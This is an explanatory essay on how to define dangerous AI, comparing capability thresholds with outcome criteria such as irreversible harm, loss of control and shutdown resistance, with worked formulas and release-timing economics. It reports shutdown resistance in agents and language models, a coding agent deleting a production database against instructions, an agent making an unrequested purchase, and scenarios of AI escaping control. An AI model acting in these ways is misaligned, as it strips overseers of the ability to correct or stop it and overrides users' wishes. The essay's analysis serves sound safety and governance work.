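# Defining Dangerous AI by Irreversible Effects or by Capability Thresholds

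## What are the two ways of deciding that an AI system is dangerous?

AI companies and governments hold some AI systems to stricter rules than others, so they need a way of telling which systems are dangerous. Most of them go by ability. Once a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, say, or break into a company's network unaided, its developer has to add safeguards or hold it back. The alternative is to go by effects: harm that nobody can undo, or a situation in which people can no longer direct the system or switch it off. (Published definitions of these effects differ, for instance on whether people could regain control later.)

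Either approach needs a trigger, which is the condition that brings a rule, a safeguard or a ban into force. A model is the trained program, and a system is the model plus the tools, software and access built around it. Much of the disagreement between the two approaches arises because ability depends mostly on the model, while effects depend on the whole system.

### Testing what a model can do

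A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers try hard to get its best performance, an effort called elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an evaluation for biological weapons. Novices work through a simulation of the core steps of an attack, with and without access to the model, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

Computer security tests can measure what a model does without human help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results from a simulated corporate network where a full attack takes 32 steps. GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, with a smaller computing budget than later models had. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, finished the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released the same month, finished it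 in 3 of 10 attempts at first and in 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. None of the listed models from February 2026 had ever finished it. Success also kept rising as testers allowed more computation, so a score means little without the computing budget.

Often, nobody can run the test that would settle whether a model has a dangerous ability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop this style of rule, describes the ideal experiment for weapons in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Testers would give determined people without expertise the model and some basic equipment, then see whether they produce and release a weapon. Testers can substitute harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty, but that is slow and expensive. As of 2024, they mostly used question sets that were much easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test is probably far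 from the dangerous ability, but passing shows little, so these tests become less useful as models improve.

Capability tests can underestimate or overestimate what a model can do. A model may fail because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, or pass because it memorised similar problems in training. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

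### Thresholds and if-then commitments

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a system counts as dangerous unless its developer adds safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an example from Anthropic's policy at the time: the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

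An if-then commitment requires that if a model crosses such a threshold by being able to do X, safeguard Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until it is. In Karnofsky's worked example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Y requires the developer to offer the model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined person seeking that advice, and to store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do this should not even keep the model. Because most tests are easier than the real task, the commitment can also include a buffer, which requires the safeguards when a model gets close to X.

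Capability thresholds were attractive partly for political reasons. People who expected the dangerous ability within a year could sign the same commitment as people who thought it would never arrive, because the second group thought the commitment would require little of them beyond some testing.

The idea dates from 2023. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, credits it to METR (a group that tests AI models), the researcher Paul Christiano, Karnofsky and the UK government, among others. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes if-then commitments as a key part of the frameworks that followed.

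That December, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six "tripwire capabilities", Karnofsky's name for the X in the formula. Two concerned chemical and biological weapons, two concerned hacking, and the others were mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. He chose them partly by the damage they might do, looking for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. But a tester applying the rule checks only whether the model has the ability, not what damage it might do.

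### From capability to harm

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that capabilities are sources of risk and should not be mistaken for risks. Several things have to happen between an ability and an injury, and it is useful to set them out as a chain:

capability → propensity → affordances → safeguards → effect → harm

Capability is what the system can do under ideal conditions. Propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use. Affordances are the tools, access and resources it can use to act on the world, such as an email account or the means to run code. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) separates affordances from permissions, which are the actions that people have authorised. For example, a system may be able to reach a social media site but lack permission to post there. Permissions are a safeguard,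 as are refusal training, monitoring and the ability to cut the system off. An effect is a change in the world, and harm is what people lose by it. If a system wipes a server that has a good backup, the effect is large but the harm may be small. Questions about reversibility concern effects and harm.

The chain fits accidents and misbehaving systems best. When a criminal uses a model, that person supplies the intention, and the model's propensity means only whether it will comply.

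Some evidence suggests that the first two links are separate. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether models will use dangerous tools, compared each model's safety score with its rating on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. The two were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of about 0.10. The finding is limited because a chatbot rating is a crude measure of ability and a poor measure of skill in biology or hacking, but it is still evidence against guessing a model's behaviour from its general strength.

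Anterola and colleagues put the later links into a formula. For each route of attack, they take

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm done by each success. The harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with AI and without it, added up over all the routes. They then multiply by an exposure factor for the way the developer releases the model, which is 1 for open public access, lower for restricted access and possibly higher when anyone can download the weights. The 32-step test is evidence about P. It gives no estimate of how many people will try, or of what their victims stand to lose.

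### Four kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger, a compute threshold, comes before any of these links. It is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties. A developer can count operations, and can forecast them before training starts. But the count is a poor guide to danger, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would use it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that the existing thresholds ignore the computation spent on running a model after training. The filter has also become less reliable. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, most of the Claude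 models that Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It reflects ability better than a count of operations does, but it leaves out what models learn in the second stage, including how to write code and solve science problems.

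Capability thresholds come next, and they depend on the first link alone.

A risk threshold is a direct limit on the probability and severity of harm. Other industries have had such thresholds for decades. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. A risk threshold for AI might limit the increase, in percentage points, in the chance that criminals use a system to do a certain amount of economic damage. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that company frameworks typically contain no such figures.

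The fourth kind is the outcome criterion, which defines danger by effects in the world rather than by skill. It has two forms, which work so differently that anyone arguing for or against "outcome rules" should say which one they mean.

A realised-outcome rule applies only after the effect has occurred. Stix and colleagues point out that California's Senate Bill 53 has such a rule, because it counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must identify, respond to and report. Google DeepMind's framework also has one, although it is listed as a capability level for AI research. That level begins "Has been used to accelerate AI development" and requires that progress has sped up substantially as a result, which no test before release could establish.

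A prospective-outcome rule applies earlier, when somebody judges the effect possible or likely enough. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to help with attacks that would bring "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" level refers to a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. Anterola and colleagues class Google DeepMind's threshold as outcome-oriented and OpenAI's as capability-oriented, and conclude that a model could meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's.

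A prospective-outcome rule becomes a risk threshold once it specifies a probability and a quantity of harm. The two still differ in emphasis: risk thresholds are usually stated in deaths or dollars, while the outcome criteria in dispute are based on the kind of effect, such as whether it is permanent or involves a loss of human control.

### One model in two deployments

Suppose a law office and a retailer use the same AI model, which can plan a long project, write working code and administer a server. The law office runs it on a computer with no internet connection, where it drafts letters and answers questions. The retailer runs it overnight as an agent, with a payment account and administrator access to the company's servers.

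| Link | Offline assistant | Agent with payment and server access |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The same | The same |
| Propensity | The same training, few occasions to act on it | The same training, many occasions |
| Affordances | Text on a screen | Money, servers, the internet |
| Safeguards | A person reads each answer before acting on it | Spending limits, logs, staff who can revoke access |
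| Possible effect | Bad advice that somebody may follow | Payments sent, records deleted, software copied to other machines |
| Possible harm | Whatever follows from taking the advice | Losses before anyone notices, some of them permanent |

A capability threshold gives the same answer for the agent and the assistant, because both use the same model. A rule based on prospective outcomes may classify only the agent as dangerous. Stix and colleagues make the same point with two military systems, one that scans archive documents and one that helps select targets, which have very little in common beyond their military use. They would limit where people deploy a system and what they connect it to.

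The offline copy may be the more dangerous one if the model can explain how to make a nerve agent, since the developer cannot monitor that copy or cut it off. Anterola and colleagues allow for this by letting the exposure factor for downloadable weights rise above 1.

It is also reasonable to treat the two deployments alike, because the developer seldom knows at release what customers will connect the model to, and the law office could turn its assistant into an agent in an afternoon. A capability threshold covers every later use, but it puts the same burden on some harmless uses as on the dangerous ones.

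### Why outcome criteria appeal, and why most rules avoid them

An outcome criterion names the harm that people fear. A capability threshold, such as a score on a virology test, is only a proxy for that harm and can miss dangerous systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) observes that a narrow ability can have serious consequences when it works through a powerful interface, and that several moderate abilities may be enough in combination. The proxy is especially weak for loss of control. Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which abilities would let a system escape human direction, or on how much of each it would need, so it is hard to say where to set a threshold.

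Judging an outcome in advance is hard because it requires estimating how many people would misuse the system, how capable they are, how well society is prepared and what the model can do. It also requires thinking of the possible misuses, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Regulators have tended to move towards quantities that are easier to measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that thresholds in regulation more often refer to computing power, revenue or spending.

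In 2024, Koessler and colleagues preferred risk thresholds in principle but advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, because risk estimates were so unreliable. Two years later, Anterola and colleagues tried to produce such estimates. They got numbers for cyberattacks, though most of these rest on assumptions they chose for illustration, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number.

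## What do irreversible, uncontrollable and resistant to shutdown mean?

People have to define an outcome before they can estimate how likely it is. The outcome criteria in dispute refer to irreversible harm, loss of human control and systems that resist being switched off. These are different things rather than degrees of one danger. Irreversibility is a property of an effect, uncontrollability is a relation between a system and the people in charge of it, and shutdown resistance is behaviour by a system that stops or delays people switching it off.

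Each of these properties can occur without the other two. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified its goal badly. The designers correct the goal immediately and the robot follows the new one, but the equipment stays broken. The harm is irreversible, although nobody lost control of the robot for long and it never resisted correction.

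Suppose several companies let AI agents buy supplies on an exchange, and the agents start outbidding each other too fast for any employee to follow. Nobody can direct them until the exchange halts trading, cancels the trades and refunds everyone. People lose control for a few minutes, but the harm is reversible and no agent resists shutdown. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) calls much larger events of this kind "accidental" loss of control. In the "adversarial" kind, a system works against the people trying to stop it.

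A system can resist shutdown without being uncontrollable or having irreversible effects. Turner and colleagues built a simulation in which a simple program moves around a grid and can reach its goal only if it first disables its off-switch. Even if it does so, the researchers can close the simulation whenever they like, and nothing outside the grid has changed.

### Irreversible harm

Strictly speaking, every event is irreversible, since nobody can return the whole world to an earlier moment. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a very simple simulation in which an agent has to push a box out of its way. The agent can push the box to the right and later push it back, but it then ends up on the other side of the box, so the original arrangement is never restored. Under a rule against all permanent change, this move would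 be as bad as pushing the box into a corner, where the agent can never get it out.

A usable definition of "irreversible" must specify four things. The first is the state to restore, which need not be the original, since a replacement server is as good as the old one if it does the same work. The second is the time allowed, because a forest may grow back but take a century. The third is the cost allowed, since a company might rebuild a lost database from paper records if it paid enough people to type them in. The fourth is the comparison case. If a firm was already failing when an AI system damaged it, restoring it to full health would do more than undo the damage.

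Harm is then irreversible when nobody can restore the earlier state, or an equivalent one, within a stated time and at a stated cost. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly lists both permanent changes and changes that take extraordinary effort, resources or time to put right among the features that contribute to a systemic risk.

*Beyond Remediation* (Duseja, 2026) settles some of these choices by defining harm as effectively irreversible when "restoration to functional equivalence is not feasible within governance-relevant time horizons". "Functional equivalence" is useful because it rules out trivial cases such as the box, but the other terms are loose. "Governance-relevant" could mean the months that a prosecution takes or the decades over which governments plan pensions, and more harms qualify if the period is shorter. "Feasible" leaves the acceptable cost of restoration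 open, and the definition contains no comparison case.

Whether a harm is irreversible also depends on whose function people are trying to restore. Duseja applies the idea to misinformation that outlasts its correction, reputations destroyed by AI-generated defamation, and job losses from large-scale automation. If software replaces most of the clerks in a town, the town may have no equivalent for the jobs it depended on, even if individual clerks find equally good work elsewhere.

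*Beyond Remediation* uses the definition to sort harms into four groups, each with a different response. Ordinary remedies are enough for damage that people can repair. Permanent harm that stays local calls for strict liability, which means the responsible party pays even if nobody proves it was at fault. Permanent harm that spreads through society calls for precautions in the system's design. Job losses from automation that works as intended are a matter for economic policy. Irreversibility alone is therefore not enough to require design precautions. A false accusation that ruins one teacher's career does permanent harm, but the response is compensation. To count as systemic, a harm must also alter relations of trust across many settings and spread faster than anyone can correct it.

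### A formal measure of irreversibility

Researchers who study side effects have had to be more exact, because they write their definitions into code. They work mostly with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A program rewarded only for crossing a room may break a vase in its path, because the reward includes no penalty for breaking it.

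Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty for disturbing the environment:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation

where β sets how heavily disturbance counts. They prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require permanent changes. An agent cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty. The agent that is crossing the room gains only a second or two by breaking the vase, so it goes round.

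To measure the deviation, they start with how easily the agent can get from one state of the world to another. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = γ^N

where N is the number of steps that the agent needs by the best route, and γ is a discount factor, usually between 0 and 1. (If chance affects the route, they take the expected value.) The state that the agent is already in scores 1. More distant states score less, and a state that the agent can never reach scores 0.

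Relative reachability compares s_t, the state that the agent has actually brought about, with s', the state that would exist if it had not acted:

deviation = average over all states s of max(R(s'; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

This gives the average loss of access to possible states of the world. The "max" discards any state that has become easier to reach.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and an agent deletes a database. Before the deletion, the state "database intact" has a reachability of 1. If the agent can restore the database from a backup in 5 steps, reachability falls to 0.9^5, or about 0.59. With no backup, it falls to 0.

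Adding a letter to the example shows what the averaging does. The agent can write or erase the letter in one step, and the deletion also takes one step. This small world has four possible states.

| State to reach | If the agent had not acted | After deletion, with a backup | After deletion, no backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database intact, no letter | 1 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Database intact, letter written | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0 |
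| Database deleted, no letter | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Database deleted, letter written | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Deviation (average loss) | 0 | 0.19 | 0.48 |

The permanent deletion scores nearly two and a half times as much as the one with a backup. With a discount factor of exactly 1, the deletion with a backup would score 0 regardless of how quickly it was repaired, and the permanent one would score 0.5.

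The discount factor therefore works like the time limit in a verbal definition. If each step is a day and the factor is 0.9, a state that takes 30 days to restore has a reachability of about 0.04, almost the same as if it were lost for good. With a factor of 0.99, its reachability is 0.74. Neither factor is more correct, so someone has to decide how long a delay is tolerable.

Averaging over many states also solves a problem with an older measure, which depended only on whether the agent could return to the comparison state. Any irreversible action got the maximum penalty, so an agent that had broken one vase got no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

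The choice of comparison state caused stranger behaviour. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt, because eating the meal would change the world permanently. In another, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off a belt. If the penalty instead compares the world with how it would be had the agent done nothing, the agent saves the vase for the reward, then puts it back on the belt to break, because it would have broken without the agent.

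Krakovna and colleagues avoid both results by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, then projecting both forward to catch delayed effects. The sushi problem could easily arise in a legal definition. A regulator who measured harm against the world before a system's release would blame the system for every permanent change that happened afterwards.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

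Turner and colleagues measure disturbance by the goals that an agent could still pursue. Their method, attainable utility preservation, starts with a set of auxiliary goals, each of which is a different way of assigning reward. The penalty for an action is

penalty = sum over auxiliary goals i of |Q_i(action) − Q_i(doing nothing)|

where Q_i is the total future reward that the agent could collect if it took that step and then pursued goal i as well as possible. They scale this sum to the agent's situation, multiply it by a number that sets how cautious the agent should be, and subtract the result from the task reward.

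The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 in their small grid simulations, but 5 were enough to make the agent avoid side effects that nobody had listed. Their explanation is that many goals depend on the same things. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and damaging factory equipment interferes with making every product the equipment could make. An agent that stays able to achieve random goals therefore tends to stay able to achieve the goal its designers should have given it.

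*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the level of caution during operation, which gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

Neither measure applies well to a whole society. The most obvious obstacle is size, since a program can list every arrangement of a small grid but nobody can list every possible state of a banking system. There are also obstacles that a faster computer would not remove.

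One problem is that relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so losing access to a state in which a patient is alive counts no more than losing access to one in which a picture hangs straight. Using random goals does not fix this. Both methods were attractive because designers did not have to specify what matters, but a legal test of harm has to specify it.

Both methods also measure what the agent can do. Suppose an agent encrypts a hospital's records and keeps the only key. The agent could decrypt them in one step, so relative reachability assigns a small loss, even though the doctors may have lost access permanently. A test for public use would have to measure what the affected people can restore.

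Harm can also have many causes. If a thousand systems flood the internet with fake photographs, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has a deviation close to zero. But together they may have permanently reduced people's trust in photographs.

### Shutdown resistance

A program can resist being switched off without fearing it. A program that is off collects no reward, so one that has learned to collect as much reward as possible may learn to disable an off-switch the same way it learns to walk round a wall.

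Relative reachability would not discourage an agent from hiding to avoid shutdown. Suppose the agent would be shut down if it did nothing, and could then reach no other state. If it hides, it can still reach all of them. It has gained access compared with being off and lost none, so the penalty is zero. This is why Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses. An agent that hides from its operators is then penalised for the abilities it has kept, and it still has no reason to switch itself off unprompted.

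Even so, the simplest version of their agent disabled its off-switch, which it had two steps to do in the simulation. The penalty compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing now. But an agent that did nothing on the first step could still disable the switch on the second, so the penalty measured little difference between the two options. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which earns 1 point per step. At their usual discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 points, yet the penalty for disabling the switch was only 1. Projecting both choices several steps ahead makes the penalty much larger, because the agent is then still on if it disabled the switch and off if it did nothing.

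Defining shutdown resistance by behaviour avoids arguments about what a system wants, but it makes the category broad. A frozen program that doesn't respond to the stop button delays its own shutdown, but few people would call that resistance. A tester would also want to check whether the behaviour depends on the prospect of shutdown, for example by seeing whether the program responds to other commands. A system could also delay shutdown without touching the switch, by copying itself to another computer or persuading an employee to wait.

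Resistance to shutdown matters most when it succeeds. Researchers have seen current language models resist shutdown in experiments, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) treats this as a possible precursor to loss of control. It classes the results as early evidence about particular abilities, not as evidence that today's systems could escape human control altogether.

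### Loss of control

Definitions of loss of control differ on whether people must be unable to regain it. The EU's Code of Practice has one of the broadest definitions. It covers the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not require the loss to last. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, this is one of four risks that the code requires developers to always assess.

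Casper and Mindermann use a narrower definition, in which AI systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* used the same phrase. Stix and colleagues pointed out that this wording left open an important case, in which people could regain control but only with great difficulty and at great cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has since included that case in its definition, which covers situations where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

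A 2025 US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still in some respects. Its list includes a system that behaves contrary to its operators' instructions or operates beyond the scope they intended.

| Definition | Whose control has failed | Must control be impossible to regain? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Humans | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Designers or operators | No |
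| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | Humans | There must be no clear path to regaining it |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Anyone | There must be no clear path to regaining it |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Anyone | No, but regaining it must be extremely costly if it is possible |

Other industries seldom treat permanence as part of the meaning of "loss of control". Stix and colleagues found that in aviation the term can refer to an aircraft leaving its intended flightpath, and in the car industry to a skid that takes the driver off course. A pilot or driver may recover from either within seconds.

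The middle column of the table matters when someone steals a model. If criminals copy a company's model and run it themselves, the company loses control of that copy, but the criminals may still be able to direct it. The theft then falls outside the Safety Report's definition, because someone still controls the model. The same applies when a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer can never recall the copies, and Casper and Mindermann describe the resulting spread of risk as irreversible, but each user can still switch off their own copy.

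Definitions also differ on whether an AI system must act to take control. Casper and Mindermann include cases in which people passively give up control, as well as cases in which systems undermine it. Gruetzemacher's accidental category likewise includes a society so dependent on AI that it can no longer agree to switch the systems off. It would be hard to say when such a society lost control. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" for this reason, although they exclude gradual disempowerment from their analysis because it is so uncertain.

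Gruetzemacher bases an emergency plan on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". If regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need a plan to contain the system and then remove the threat. If it would be impossible, no response will work, so only efforts made beforehand are useful. Whether people can regain control depends partly on what they have built around the system. Power stations that people can shut down by hand, or machines that run only with authorisation built into their hardware, could make recovery extremely costly rather than impossible.

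Regaining control can itself cause irreversible harm. For the most severe incidents, Gruetzemacher considers shutting down critical infrastructure, including electricity, and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. People who depend on life-support machines could die in a shutdown that restored human control.

### Deviation, Bounded and Strict loss of control

Read literally, the EU definition covers things that already happen. Stix and colleagues cite a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being told explicitly to change nothing. In another case, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. In both cases people failed to direct the system reliably, but they could easily stop it afterwards.

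In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues try to distinguish such incidents from catastrophes. They reviewed 130 works on AI risk and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate the cost of the outcome. Four ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involved a war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

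They plotted the 12 on a graph with two axes. Severity means how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence means how difficult it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to interrupt the harmful process that it has already started. They then divided the graph into three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it easily. The database deletion and the unwanted purchase belong here.
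- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall into this group. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal, but people eventually take the affected systems offline.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as possible. It contains the four extinction scenarios.

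Stix and colleagues draw the line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion in losses. They started from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. The same assessment used a threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure, so a much lower line would have been just as easy to defend.

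They argue that the EU definition should not include Deviation. One reason is that none of the 12 scenarios falls below the line, since even the least costly comes to about $30 billion. This is weak evidence, because people who write about AI risk tend to choose catastrophes, and the method left out 28 scenarios too vague to price. Their better reason is that the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and one unwanted purchase meets neither condition.

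The larger weakness is the use of money to measure both axes. Stix and colleagues convert the estimated cost of each scenario into a score:

score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion)

This puts the $1.4 billion line at 62 and extinction at about 100. An event that costs $1 million scores 41. The scenarios rarely contain enough detail to estimate persistence separately, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence. They acknowledge that the two are not always equivalent, but consider them close enough for these scenarios.

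As a result, all 12 points must lie on one diagonal line. The graph ranks scenarios by cost and cannot provide evidence that severe events are also persistent. Money is also a doubtful measure of severity. The same number of deaths may cause a smaller financial loss in a poor country than in a rich one, and a figure of about $550 trillion for human extinction puts a price on something irreplaceable.

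Persistence also differs from irreversibility. Stix and colleagues compare persistence to the difficulty of stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall. Persistence doesn't include the difficulty of standing the fallen dominoes up again. An AI system that destroys the only copy of an archive in one second and then stops has low persistence, but the loss is irreversible. If the archive is worth less than $1.4 billion, the event is a Deviation.

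The three degrees have no obvious place for a system that does little damage but that nobody can stop. Casper and Mindermann describe existing projects in which AI agents earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and report fears that some systems could become something like an invasive species online. A program like this might do very little damage for years. It would be a Deviation if classified by damage, even if no one could shut it down.

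## Why treat irreversible harm differently from equal harm that can be undone?

Permanent harm often adds up to more than temporary harm because it usually lasts longer, but a proper count of the total damage would already include that. In the 1970s, economists studying whether to develop wild land found a separate reason for caution. If people expect to learn more later, making a choice now that they cannot change takes away their chance to use what they learn.

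Arrow and Fisher (1974) made this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974) made a similar one in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) describes Arrow and Fisher's example in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Authorities must decide whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to logging before they know the costs and benefits of logging. If they wait, they can still log the forest later, but if they log it now and then learn that it was worth more standing, they cannot bring it back.

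By logging now, the authorities give up what economists call quasi-option value. The OECD defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action. It exists only if people are uncertain, have a chance to learn more and cannot undo the action. It applies even to someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about average results.

### A release decision over two periods

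Suppose a developer can release an AI system now or one period later. Releasing it brings a benefit of 10 per period. The system has a 20% chance of being bad, in which case it also causes harm of 40 per period. Everyone will know after the first period whether it is bad, even if the developer has not released it, perhaps because laboratory tests will have finished. For simplicity, a benefit next period counts as much as one now.

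A period of release without this knowledge is worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 on average. The developer has three options:

- **Release that the developer can undo:** 2 in the first period. In the second, the developer keeps a good system running and withdraws a bad one, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The total is 10.
- **Release that nobody can undo:** 2 in each period, for a total of 4.
- **Waiting:** nothing in the first period, then 8 from releasing the system only if it is good. The total is 8.

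The developer should therefore release the system if it can be withdrawn later and wait if it cannot, even though the probability of harm and the amount of harm per period are the same in both cases.

Here, "undo" means only that withdrawing the system stops further harm; the harm from the first period remains. If a bad system would keep doing 40 units of harm per period after its withdrawal, perhaps because it had already copied itself elsewhere, withdrawing it would achieve nothing and release would again be worth 4.

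*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it. If the developer waits but learns nothing, the best remaining choice is to release in the second period, which is worth 2 on average. Waiting with learning is worth 8, so the quasi-option value is 6. Releasing an irreversible system immediately is worth 4, so a developer who forgot that information was coming would value waiting at 2 instead of 8 and wrongly release the system immediately.

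Fisher and Hanemann were correcting another economist, who had confused quasi-option value with the overall advantage of waiting. That advantage is only 4 in this example, and it can be negative. If the chance of a bad system were 10%, quasi-option value would still be 3, but irreversible release would be worth 12 and waiting only 9. Waiting is the better choice only when that chance is above one in seven. Arrow and Fisher accepted this, writing that an action's irreversibility "does not mean that it should not be undertaken".

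### When only release reveals the harm

The case for waiting depends heavily on how the developer can learn whether the system is bad. Suppose laboratory tests reveal nothing, so the developer can find out only by releasing it. A developer who waits then knows no more in the second period than in the first, so waiting is worth 2. Irreversible release is still worth 4, so it is now the better choice.

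Fisher and Hanemann call this "dependent learning", and give the example of drilling exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. They thought independent learning was often more relevant in environmental disputes. For example, a biologist can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down.

For AI, the answer probably varies with the harm. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) contrasts "lab learning" with learning by doing. Laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way inside and outside the laboratory, so regulators can rely on them for medicines and many physical products. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change people's behaviour once millions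 use it.

Economists disagree about how fast society should adopt AI, largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn of its harms. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and speeding up later. They also find that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. As Gans points out, their model assumes that people learn about the harms as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans assumes that people learn from use and finds a stronger case for early adoption, especially if society can reverse it.

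### What the argument implies for staged release

A developer who can learn only from release does not have to choose between releasing to everyone and releasing to nobody. In Gans's model, the developer releases to a fraction x of users in the first period. If the system is bad, the chance of discovering this is also x. If no harm appears, the developer can release to everyone in the second period. If harm does appear, an irreversible release stays at x. With the numbers above,

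expected value = 2 + 8x − 6x²

This is 2 if the developer waits and 4 if it releases the system to everyone, but it peaks at about 4.67 when x is two-thirds. If the developer releases to two-thirds of users and sees no harm, the chance that the system is bad falls from 20% to about 8%.

| Choice in the first period | People learn without release | People learn only from release |
|---|---|---|
| Full release, reversible | 10 | 10 |
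| Full release, irreversible | 4 | 4 |
| Release to two-thirds, irreversible | 5.33 | 4.67 |
| Wait | 8 | 2 |

The two-thirds figure is only illustrative, because it assumes that a release to 10% of users has a 10% chance of revealing the harm. Fisher and Hanemann stress that the right decision depends on how much information each amount of development produces. If a release to 1% of users were enough to reveal everything, an irreversible release of that size would be worth 7.96, almost as much as waiting for a reliable laboratory test. In that case, the first stage should be very small. But a small trial will probably miss a harm that appears only when nearly everyone uses the system, or only after the trial ends, and may give false reassurance.

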